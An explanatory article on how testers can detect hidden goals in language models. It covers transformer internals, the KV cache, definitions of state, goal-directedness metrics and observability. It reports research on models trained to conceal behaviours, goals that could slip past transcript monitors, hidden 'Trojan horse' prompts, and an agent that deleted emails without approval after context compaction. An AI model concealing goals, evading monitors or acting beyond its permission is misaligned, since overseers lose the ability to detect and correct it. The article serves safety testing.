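# Testing language models for hidden goals: which definition of internal state to use

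## Background: how a transformer writes text and what a hidden goal is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers build chatbots and software agents on such models. Safety testers want to know, among other things, whether a model has a hidden goal, which is a tendency to bring about some outcome that the model does not disclose and that ordinary tests may not reveal. A test for hidden goals assumes some notion of the model's internal state, but researchers use that phrase in several ways. Understanding the differences is easier with some knowledge of how a model produces text and what engineers and mathematicians mean by "state".

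### From one token to the next

Most modern language models are decoder-only transformers, a type of neural network that reads text from left to right. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The transcript is all the text in the model's context so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output.

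*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the transformer architecture using the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". What happens to the last token, "it"?

The model first looks up "it" in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one list of numbers (a vector) for each token in the vocabulary. In the original transformer of 2017 this vector had 512 numbers. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it has 16,384. At this stage the vector holds nothing about chickens or roads, and every "it" in every sentence starts from the same one. (The model also needs to know where in the text the token stands. Some models add a second vector for the position, and others build the position into the attention step described below.)

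The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Each layer has two main parts, a feedforward network and attention. The feedforward network works on each position separately. Attention is the only operation that makes one token's computation depend on another's (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026).

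Attention works by comparison. At each position, the layer multiplies the residual stream by three matrices of learned weights to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute the attention output for "it", the layer

1. takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at every position up to and including "it", which gives one score per position;
2. divides each score by the square root of the key's length, to keep the numbers in a manageable range;
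3. turns the scores into weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax;
4. adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the sum would consist mostly of the first position's value. Another matrix brings the sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. A layer runs many of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads per layer.

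In the chicken sentence, the weights on "chicken" and "road" may well both be high. The sentence could continue "was too tired", where "it" means the chicken, or "was too wide", where "it" means the road. The words up to "it" don't settle which is meant, so the vector at that position may carry some information about both.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by another matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A much simpler procedure, separate from the network and called sampling, then picks a token. It may always take the most probable token, or draw at random from the *k* most probable, or draw from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold. If it picks "was", it appends "was" to the transcript, the model looks up the token's embedding, and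 the process repeats at the next position. The model does not receive the probabilities of the other tokens as input.

### The KV cache

When the model processes "was", attention at each layer uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The model has already computed these, so the software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. It doesn't need to store old queries, because a position's query is used only to compute that position's own output.

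A transformer generates text in two phases. In the first (prefill), it processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the second (decode), it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and compares the token's query with every key stored there.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. Each layer has four key-value heads, and for every token each head stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each, at two bytes per number. That comes to 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, or about 136 kilobytes, per token. Twenty turns of conversation take up more than 100 megabytes. With long transcripts, the cache can become the main limit on memory (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language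 Models*).

Once the model has computed the entries for a position, they do not change. When the model processes a prompt in parallel, it could in principle compare each query with the keys of later tokens. Developers block this with a mask that sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. At the first layer, the key and value at "it" depend only on the embedding and position of "it". At the second layer, they depend on what the first layer computed for "it" and the tokens before it, and so on up the stack. The weights are also fixed while the model runs, so adding a token at the end of the text leaves every earlier entry unchanged, and the transcript therefore determines the cache. In some systems, the surrounding software discards or compresses old entries to save memory, but the network itself has no step that rewrites them.

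If the sentence continues "was too tired", then "it" means the chicken, but the cache entries at "it" still reflect what the model computed when "it" could also have meant the road. If the model works out the answer, that answer goes into the residual stream at "tired" or a later token. A cache entry therefore records what the model computed from the text up to that point, so a tester who finds something in it knows that no later text put it there.

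Information in the cache also moves only upwards through the layers. Whatever layer 20 adds to the residual stream at one position becomes available to later positions from layer 21 upwards. It can reach their lower layers only through the text, when the model produces a token that reflects it and that token enters as input.

### What "state" means

In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering physical systems, the state of a system is a summary of its past. MIT's *Topic 5 addendum* (2010), a set of aerospace engineering lecture slides, defines it as the information needed at a given time to predict the system's outputs from then on, given its inputs over the same period. Chen's *State Space Intro* gives the example of a mass on a spring. Predicting how the mass will move requires its current position and velocity and the future forces on it, but not how it came to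 have that position and velocity.

A state can be much smaller than the input history it summarizes. The MIT slides describe an accumulator, a system whose output is the sum of all its past inputs. Its state is a single number, the running total, however long its history. A pure time delay, which repeats its input *T* seconds later, needs a larger state. Predicting its output requires all the input from the last *T* seconds, and in continuous time no finite list of numbers can hold an arbitrary stretch of input.

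Automata theory, which studies idealised computing machines, uses "state" in the same way. Suppose a machine reads a string of zeros and ones and reports, after each digit, whether it has read an even or an odd number of ones. After a million digits there are 2^1,000,000 possible histories, but the machine needs only two states, "even" and "odd". If two histories lead to the same state, the machine will respond identically to any further input. *The structure of state-space models* describes the pattern common to all these systems, in which a part without memory computes outputs and state updates, and a memory holds the state between steps. Electromechanical devices, digital computers and software all fit this pattern.

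A transformer fits this description too. The network with its fixed weights is the part without memory. The history is the sequence of tokens so far, the inputs are whatever text the user or other software adds next, and the outputs are the tokens the model produces. Because sampling is partly random, predicting the output here means correctly predicting the probabilities of possible outputs.

According to the MIT slides, the choice of state is not unique. For the accumulator, the running total works, but so does twice the running total, or the running total plus an unneeded list of all past inputs. Engineers often prefer the smallest adequate summary, but the definition does not require it. For a transformer, the KV cache together with the newest token is one state, and the transcript alone is another. A far smaller summary may also predict the model's behaviour equally well, though the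 model might not store that summary anywhere in recognisable form.

### When the state is out of sight

So far the observer could in principle look at the state directly, but often the observer sees only a system's output and has to infer the state from it. The standard mathematical tool for this is the hidden Markov model. It assumes that a process is always in one of a fixed set of states, that the chance of each next state depends only on the current one, and that each output depends only on the state that produced it.

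*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates it with a task invented by the computer scientist Jason Eisner. A climatologist in 2799 has no weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but has a diary that lists how many ice creams Eisner ate each day. Each day's weather, hot or cold, is the hidden state, and the number of ice creams he ate is the visible output.

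| | Hot day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first day is of this kind | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a hot day follows | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a cold day follows | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of 1 ice cream | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of 2 ice creams | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of 3 ice creams | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose the diary begins with a day of three ice creams. A hot first day with three ice creams has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and a cold one has 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the probability that the first day was hot is about 94%. On the second day Eisner ate only one. Summing over both possibilities for the first day gives 0.0404 for a hot second day and 0.069 for a cold one, so the probability that the second day was hot is 0.0404 / 0.1094, or about 37%. With that figure, the climatologist no longer needs the diary entries to calculate that the third day has a 54% chance of being hot and a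 26% chance of three ice creams.

In this example, "the state" could mean two things. It could mean the weather, which is a fact about the process and is either hot or cold. It could also mean the climatologist's 37%, which summarizes the evidence and which researchers call a belief state. A language model trained on the diary would be in the climatologist's position, since its only evidence would also be the ice creams.

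### What a hidden goal is

As defined at the start, a hidden goal involves a tendency to bring about an outcome. The model's outputs have to favour that outcome across a range of situations, so a single odd answer is not enough. The definition does not require the model to want or experience anything.

Researchers have deliberately built models of this kind. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it when asked directly. Training does not always implant the behaviour reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only 7 showed their documented behaviour consistently enough to meet criteria set in advance.

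It is harder to tell whether a model has a goal when nobody planted one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. Watching behaviour has well-known weaknesses. A model may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a model with an unwanted goal may behave well during a test because doing so serves the goal.

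Their own experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a maze drawn in text towards a goal square. In one version, the maze also contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. It may have had a goal of collecting keys, or it may only have learned that keys in mazes tend to matter. In the ordinary maze task, the researchers also trained probes, which are small models that read a variable from another model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the position of the goal square. This shows that the model represents where the goal square is, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a goal.

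Suppose two testers examine the same model, which gives purchasing advice and seems to favour one supplier. The first tester takes "state" to mean whatever about the past makes a difference to future replies. She compares conversations and finds that after certain openings, but not others, the model steers customers towards the supplier many turns later. She reports that the model carries a goal from the opening onwards. The second tester takes "state" to mean the vectors in the KV cache. He looks for an entry that encodes the preference and that the model uses when processing later tokens. He finds none, because the model works out the preference afresh from the conversation each time a purchase comes up, so he reports that the model carries no such goal. Both have measured correctly, and repeating the measurements will not resolve their disagreement, which is about which state a claim about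 a hidden goal should refer to.

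## Stating the claim: four ways a goal can reach a later token

The two testers of the purchasing model could have avoided their disagreement by wording the claim more precisely before they measured anything. "The model has a hidden goal of favouring this supplier" is hard to refute because it does not specify when the goal is active or how it gets from one part of the conversation to another. A narrower claim is that when the customer's first message mentions a deadline, the model chooses the supplier at that point, stores the choice in the KV cache, and uses it when a purchase comes up later. A tester can check this by changing the cache entries at the first message. If the later recommendations stay the same, the claim is false.

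### The four routes

A goal can influence a later token in four ways.

- A built-in goal is part of the weights, so it is present in every context. The purchasing model may have learned in training to favour the supplier, whatever the customer writes.
- A written goal is in the transcript, either plainly or in code. The developer's instructions may name the supplier, or the model may have left itself a note in its earlier output.
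- A re-derived goal is one that the model works out afresh from the transcript whenever it needs it. No message tells the model to favour the supplier, but each time a purchase comes up, the model reaches that conclusion from the customer's earlier remarks.
- A stored goal is one that the model works out at one token position and keeps in the KV cache, where later positions read it.

Re-derived and stored goals are easy to confuse because in both cases the model reads cached keys and values, the only way attention can reach earlier text. They differ in whether the entries it reads hold clues to the goal or the goal already inferred. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, draws much the same contrast between recomputing an intention from the raw input and consulting one computed earlier. It also notes a spectrum between the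 two, since a model can read representations from any stage of its processing.

In one of that study's experiments, the researchers forced a random word into each model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. When the researchers added the activation pattern for that word at the tokens before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had intended the word. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended at least partly on what it had computed before the word appeared.

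Rhyming couplets are a small example of both routes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave open models a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and had them write the second. At the line break, they replaced the model's residual stream with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The model was therefore using something held at the line break, much like a stored goal. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, the same change did almost nothing. Those models went back to the rhyme word itself, which is closer to re-deriving. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between the models was wide.

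A model can store information without having computed it for later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which the model computes features because later tokens will need them, from "breadcrumbs", in which features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones. A stored goal could arise either way, so a claim that a model stores a goal can leave open which of the two occurred.

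### Changing the text, the cache or the model

Changing the conditions of the conversation affects a goal differently depending on its route. The table shows the expected effects of four such changes.

| Route | Someone edits out the text the goal depends on | A summary replaces the transcript | The software discards the cache and recomputes it from the same text | Another model continues the text |
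|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Goal stays | Goal stays | Goal stays | Goal goes, unless the other model has it too |
| Written | Goal goes | Goal stays if the summary repeats it | Goal stays | Goal stays if the other model can read it and acts on it |
| Re-derived | Goal goes | Goal stays if the summary keeps the clues | Goal stays | Goal stays if the other model draws the same conclusion |
| Stored | Goal goes once the software recomputes the cache | Goal stays if the summary keeps the clues or states the conclusion | Goal stays, because the model computes the same entries again | Goal stays if the other model draws the same conclusion |

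The rows for re-derived and stored goals are almost the same, so a tester can't reliably tell the two apart using any of these changes. Doing that requires editing the cache directly.

Removing a goal by editing the transcript is difficult because the goal can leave traces in more than one place. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. For 15 steps, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to maximise profit. They then rewrote that prompt to ask for low emissions instead and ran 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Because the system prompt comes first in the transcript, changing it means recomputing every later cache entry, so a copy of the goal stored under the old prompt would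 not have survived. The most likely source of the old goal is the record of 15 steps of profit-seeking trades, which remained in the transcript. A tester who removes an instruction therefore also has to deal with the text the model produced while following it.

When a long session approaches the model's context limit, the software running the agent routinely asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's condition.

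The summary kept the condition in 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 that lost it, 47 still had no unapproved deletions. Something else prevented the deletions in those 47 sessions, perhaps caution learned in training or the way the summary described the task, so behaviour that persists after a summary does not prove that the summary carried the goal.

In a wider test, the summarizers Wang and colleagues examined kept only 17% of such conditions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Compaction can thus remove a written restriction but leave in place a built-in goal that the restriction restrained. It can also turn a stored goal into a written one, if the model that holds the goal writes the summary and puts the goal into words.

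Discarding and recomputing the cache leaves all four kinds of goal in place. Qasim and colleagues showed that a model that always picks the most probable token produces exactly the same text afterwards. Recomputation does remove anything that did not come from the text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers amplified the internal features for a different rhyme while Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme. When the researchers then gave the models the altered text without the amplification, the original rhyme came back nearly 60% of the time, so the new rhyme had depended largely on the altered activations rather than on the words alone. Such a change can also last. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations only while it was processing an earlier turn, and the model could still detect the change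 later from the cached entries.

Handing the text to another model tests whether the text is enough to convey the goal. In a second experiment, Menon and colleagues took a 30-step session in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from its profit goal and had newer models continue it. None of the newer models had drifted when they ran the whole session themselves. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held to the original goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took up the drift, so the text was enough to pass it on to some models. The result for GPT-5.1 shows only that it did not adopt the drifted goal, which the text could still have contained.

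*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found two ways a model can use another model's written reasoning on a problem. Sometimes the second model picked out an answer that was already there, and sometimes a partial chain of reasoning helped it work out the rest. For goals, the first case corresponds to the written route and the second to the re-derived route.

Changing the model also changes how familiar the text is. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that each of five chat models was more certain of the next token when it read its own replies than when it read those of the other four. A tester should therefore also give the new model a similar transcript without the suspected goal, to see how it behaves with unfamiliar text in general. A summary and a change of model may also happen at the same time. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, for example, compacts a conversation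 by prompting the model for a "handoff summary for another LLM" (the prompt is reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, 2026). If the model does change at that point and the goal disappears, the tester cannot tell which of the two changes removed it.

The route also determines what a developer can do about an unwanted goal. Starting a new conversation removes written, re-derived and stored goals, but a built-in goal remains until someone changes the weights. A monitor that reads the transcript can catch a written goal if it can decode the text, but it may miss a re-derived goal because each clue can look harmless. A tool that scans the cache might find a stored goal before the model acts on it, but a re-derived goal may not exist anywhere until the model uses it.

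### What makes it a goal and not a memory

Much of the information in a model's internal state has nothing to do with goals. The purchasing model may keep the customer's name in its cache for the whole conversation, and changing the name there may change how the model addresses the customer, but the name is not a goal. A state variable should count as a goal only if it persists, it steers the model towards the same outcome when the obstacles change, and altering it alters the model's behaviour.

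A thermostat's setting meets all three. It persists from hour to hour. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer to reach the same temperature, and if someone turns the dial, the room ends up warmer or cooler. A log of yesterday's temperatures also persists, but it doesn't control the heating.

Researchers have long used these conditions to study living and engineered systems. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* names persistence under disturbance and adaptation as the two classical criteria. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* uses the term equifinality for reaching the same result from different starting points. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

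That definition suggests an experiment. Suppose the purchasing model places orders by entering a code, and code 7 has always meant the favoured supplier. The tester swaps the codes, so that 7 now sends the order to a competitor, and tells the model about the swap. The model should start entering the supplier's new code if it has the goal of sending business there, but it will keep entering 7 if it has only learned that habit.

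The third condition rules out information that is present but unused. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the residual stream there had almost no effect on the rhyme. The maze probes of Arghal and colleagues also don't show that the model uses the information they read.

A re-derived goal can persist without any cache entry holding it from one purchase to the next, as long as the model reaches the same conclusion each time. The goal is then a property of the history and the weights, so a tester has to look for it by comparing histories.

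*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural tests depend on how the researcher formalises goals and agents, and that tests on a model's internals depend on what the researcher takes the internal states to mean. The three conditions don't remove that problem, since the tester still chooses which outcome to look for and which obstacles to vary. Stating those choices in the claim at least lets others dispute them.

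### Measuring goals from behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does. Their measure requires a candidate utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of success the system could achieve, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the real system, and calculate how much better it predicts than random guessing.

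Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20%. The best prediction uses those same probabilities, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting 50% for each direction gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

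The measure has limits that matter for language models. Researchers cannot calculate it from observation alone, because they have to be able to try out other behaviours in the same environment. The score can also change when the system meets a different mix of situations, and it may be misleadingly low if the researcher overlooks the outcome the system really pursues. Applying the measure to a model's own text is uninformative unless the utility function is restricted, since any fixed pattern of output maximises some utility function. The tester therefore has to name the suspected goal before looking at the output.

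A low score on a task may also mean that the model lacks the ability to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices produce a 14 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower when it could build an 18 cm one by using its skills fully. Its score is 3/4, even if a more skilled model could build a taller tower. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated the combined result.

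The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025. The models stacked blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Some tests resembled the conditions described above for a goal. In one task, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and in another, its tower collapsed and the researchers recorded whether it rebuilt.

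The method measures only how well a model pursues the written goal in its prompt. At most, a hidden goal could lower the score, but so could lack of effort or, as Everitt and colleagues point out, training the model to keep its answers short.

Even unlimited data on a system's behaviour can leave a tester unable to predict what it would do under changed conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this under generous assumptions: the system always chooses what it expects to be best, the observer knows what the system values, and the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it is observed. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose outcomes also depend on blood pressure. The observer wants to predict which treatment the AI would choose if another drug fixed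 every patient's blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models fit all the observations equally well but lead to opposite choices.

The paper gives an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a choice. Watching the system in several environments gives tighter limits, which is a reason to vary the obstacles in a test. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much data there is.

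The assumption that the observer knows what the system values fails when the system has a hidden goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if the system pursues an unknown substitute for the value the observer measures, the observer can infer nothing from its behaviour about its choices in a new environment. The observer can infer something if they can assume how closely the substitute is related to the measured value. A behavioural test for a hidden goal therefore needs a stated hypothesis about the goal, or evidence from inside the model.

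### The running example

A small text source can illustrate these distinctions with exact numbers. A fair coin sets a hidden goal G to A or B before each transcript begins. The source then produces hint tokens, each chosen independently given G, and replies "a" or "b" to occasional queries.

| | G = A | G = B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a hint is x | 0.7 | 0.3 |
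| Chance that a hint is y | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the reply is "a" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the reply is "b" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In a second version, everything is the same except that the first token states G outright.

Suppose a language model has learned these probabilities from many transcripts and has to write the reply. In the first version, it has to infer the goal from the hints. After a single x, the probability of A is 0.7, so the model replies "a" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. In the second version, it reads the first token and, if that token is A, replies "a" with probability 0.9, whatever the hints.

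MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives different scores for the two versions. If the utility function rewards replies that match the first token, the second version scores 0.37 nats out of a possible 0.69. The first version, with one hint and a utility function that rewards "a" after x and "b" after y, scores only 0.05 nats. The model is less certain which goal to pursue, and from outside this looks like weak pursuit. If the tester leaves G out and rewards only "a", the second version scores zero, because over many transcripts the model replies "a" and "b" equally often.

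The example can represent all four routes. A model with A built into its weights would reply "a" 90% of the time even after a long run of y's. In the first version, a model could re-derive the goal by rereading all the hints when the query arrives, or store it by updating an estimate of the goal at each hint and reading the latest one from the cache. After a single x, both methods give "a" with probability 0.66. In the second version, the goal is written.

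## Checking what the model can keep that the transcript does not show

A stored goal sits in the KV cache, which people reading the conversation cannot see. Before looking for one, a tester should know that anyone with the full transcript and the weights can recompute everything in the cache of an ordinary text-only transformer. This is true only under a few conditions, which some systems do not meet.

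### Why the transcript determines the cache

Write h(p, l) for the residual stream at position p as it enters layer l, counting layers from zero. In the common transformer design that Qasim and colleagues analyse, layer l stores this key and value for position p:

key(p, l) = R(p) × W_K × norm(h(p, l))

value(p, l) = W_V × norm(h(p, l))

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard size. W_K and W_V are weight matrices, and R(p) is a rotation that depends only on the position number. Neither formula contains anything random or left over from an earlier conversation.

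The text determines h(p, 0), and each later layer takes its input entirely from the layer below, so the text determines every key and value in every layer. Sampling is random, but its only result that reaches the network is the chosen token, which is part of the transcript.

Qasim and colleagues tested six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, and each model wrote the same 30 tokens with and without the cache. Reprocessing the whole text at every step took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long as using the cache. They also rebuilt the keys and values from saved residual stream vectors, and in five models these matched the cache bit for bit.

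The exception was Gemma 3-4B. In 29 of its 34 layers, each position attends only to a window of recent tokens, and according to the paper, these layers number positions from the start of the window. The rebuilt keys used positions counted from the start of the text, so their rotation was wrong, although the values still matched. When the researchers ran Gemma with a simple recomputation that ignored the windows, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance level. The text still determines Gemma's cache, but a tester has to follow the model's rules for windows and positions to rebuild it.

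Another of their experiments used two questions, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" While the model was processing the question about France, they replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from the question about Australia. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gave for the Australian question. This had to happen, because the replacement left nothing from the question about France for the higher layers to use. The experiment confirms that the software follows the equations, but it isn't independent evidence about what models store.

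The result also requires replacing the vectors at all positions, not just the last, because higher layers can still use information from earlier positions. A tester who searches only the last position's vector for a stored goal may therefore miss it.

### How much larger the cache is than the text

Gemma 3-4B caches 139,264 bytes, or 1,114,112 bits, for each token. The model's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, roughly 2^18, so 18 bits are enough to identify a token. The cache is thus about 62,000 times the size of the text. A conversation of 1,000 tokens fits in 2,250 bytes, from which the model computes about 139 megabytes of keys and values.

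The extra bits hold the results of computation. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people can't see them just by looking at the number. Someone who has worked them out can write them down and reuse them. A cache can likewise hold a conclusion that follows from the text only for a model with these particular weights. The cache is redundant for anyone who can recompute it from the text and the weights, but a person or monitor that reads only the text may still miss the conclusion.

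### Different activations, same behaviour

The text determines the activations, and the reverse is almost always true. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last position of a standard decoder-only transformer.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two prompts produce different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and the researchers show that ordinary gradient descent cannot move them into it.

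The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and weights that start out random. Someone could still deliberately create a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the guarantee does not cover models whose weights have been rounded to save memory. In practice, collisions seem to be very rare. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart at the last layer, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

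The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. In Gemma 3-4B, the residual stream at one position takes 5,120 bytes, or 40,960 bits. At 18 bits per token, there are more possible texts of 2,276 tokens than possible vectors, so some texts of that length must share a final vector. The cache as a whole doesn't have this limit because it grows with the text.

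Nikolaou and colleagues also built a method that recovers the prompt from the activations. Given the vectors at every position in one layer, it tries tokens at the first position until one produces the given vector, then does the same at the second, and so on. Anyone who obtains a model's cached activations can therefore probably recover the conversation.

A difference in activations is therefore weak evidence for a tester. In the running example, the probability of goal A is 0.5 whether the transcript gives the hints x then y or y then x. A model that has learned the source should reply "a" half the time in both cases, but its activations will differ because the texts differ. Similarly, a tester could always be able to tell activations after a suspicious opening from those after an innocent one, even if the opening had no effect on anything the model later did.

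In a real model, some of this difference also reaches the output. The probability of "a" might be 0.501 after one transcript and 0.498 after the other. A tester who compares behaviour therefore has to decide in advance how large a difference matters.

### Whether an outsider can work out the state

Control engineers call a system observable if you can work out its initial state from its outputs, and reconstructible if you can work out its current state from them. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to language models.

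In the proof, the model's state is the last c tokens of text, where c is the length of its context window. The proof is short because the model's output becomes its state. At each step, the model adds its new token at one end and drops the oldest from the other. After t steps, an observer who has seen the output knows the last t tokens of the state, and after c steps knows all of it. An observer who can also see the starting text knows the state from the beginning.

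The result does not hold if the model can feed arbitrary vectors, rather than tokens, back into itself. Liu and colleagues prove that some such models produce the same visible output forever while their internal state changes. The proof shows only that this is possible, so a given model with vector feedback may not behave this way.

A hidden system prompt also makes a model unobservable. The researchers gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B one of 100 possible one-token system prompts and watched up to 100 tokens of output. In the worst case, 35% of the system prompts gave identical output in GPT-2 and 20% did in LLaMA-2-7B. When the researchers used vectors that did not correspond to any token, the figures were 70% and 15%. When the models carried part of their previous internal output forward in the hidden prompt, about 80% of the possible memory settings were indistinguishable in GPT-2 and 30% in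 LLaMA-2-7B. In GPT-2, a carefully optimised user prompt cut the largest group of indistinguishable one-token system prompts to about 1% of 1,000 candidates, but it did not separate them all.

A model can give the same output under two different prompts at first and still diverge later. Liu and colleagues built hidden vector prompts, which they call Trojan horses, that leave the first part of a reply unchanged and then alter the rest. With one of these prompts, LLaMA-2-7B was asked whether large language models are dangerous. It began with the same bland definition it gave under a harmless prompt, then told the reader to visit a suspicious link. Making such a prompt took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards and did not change the model's weights.

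The paper also says that text-only models with no hidden prompts are observable, "so they cannot be used as Trojan Horses". This is true of Trojan horses hidden in a prompt, and the paper says it sets aside models altered by fine-tuning. But the claim would be wrong about hidden goals in general. The AuditBench models described earlier read and write ordinary text, but their concerning behaviours come from training, so a tester can see every token in a conversation with one of them and still not know what it will do next.

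Observability rules out hidden variables, but a model can still follow a hidden rule, because observability assumes that the observer already knows how states produce outputs. For example, a purchasing model may have learned to favour one supplier whenever a customer mentions a deadline. The deadline appears in the conversation, so the observer knows the full state. But the rule connecting the deadline to the supplier is in the weights, and reading the conversation does not reveal it.

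### When the visible transcript is not enough

The argument so far holds only if the tester has all the text and the model starts from that text alone. The table lists common ways these conditions can fail.

| System | What the tester may not see | What determines the state |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a hidden system prompt or hidden reasoning | Some of the text | The full transcript, including the hidden text |
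| Model that reasons by feeding vectors back into itself | The vectors | The full transcript, if the vectors involve no random choices and the tester can rerun the same steps |
| Model with recurrent or state-space layers | A memory that the model updates at each token | All the text since the memory was last reset |
| Model whose memory updates are partly random | The memory and the random choices | The text and a record of the random choices |
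| Transformer whose software drops old text but keeps later cache entries | Traces of the old text in those entries | The transcript, including the dropped text, and a record of what the software dropped |

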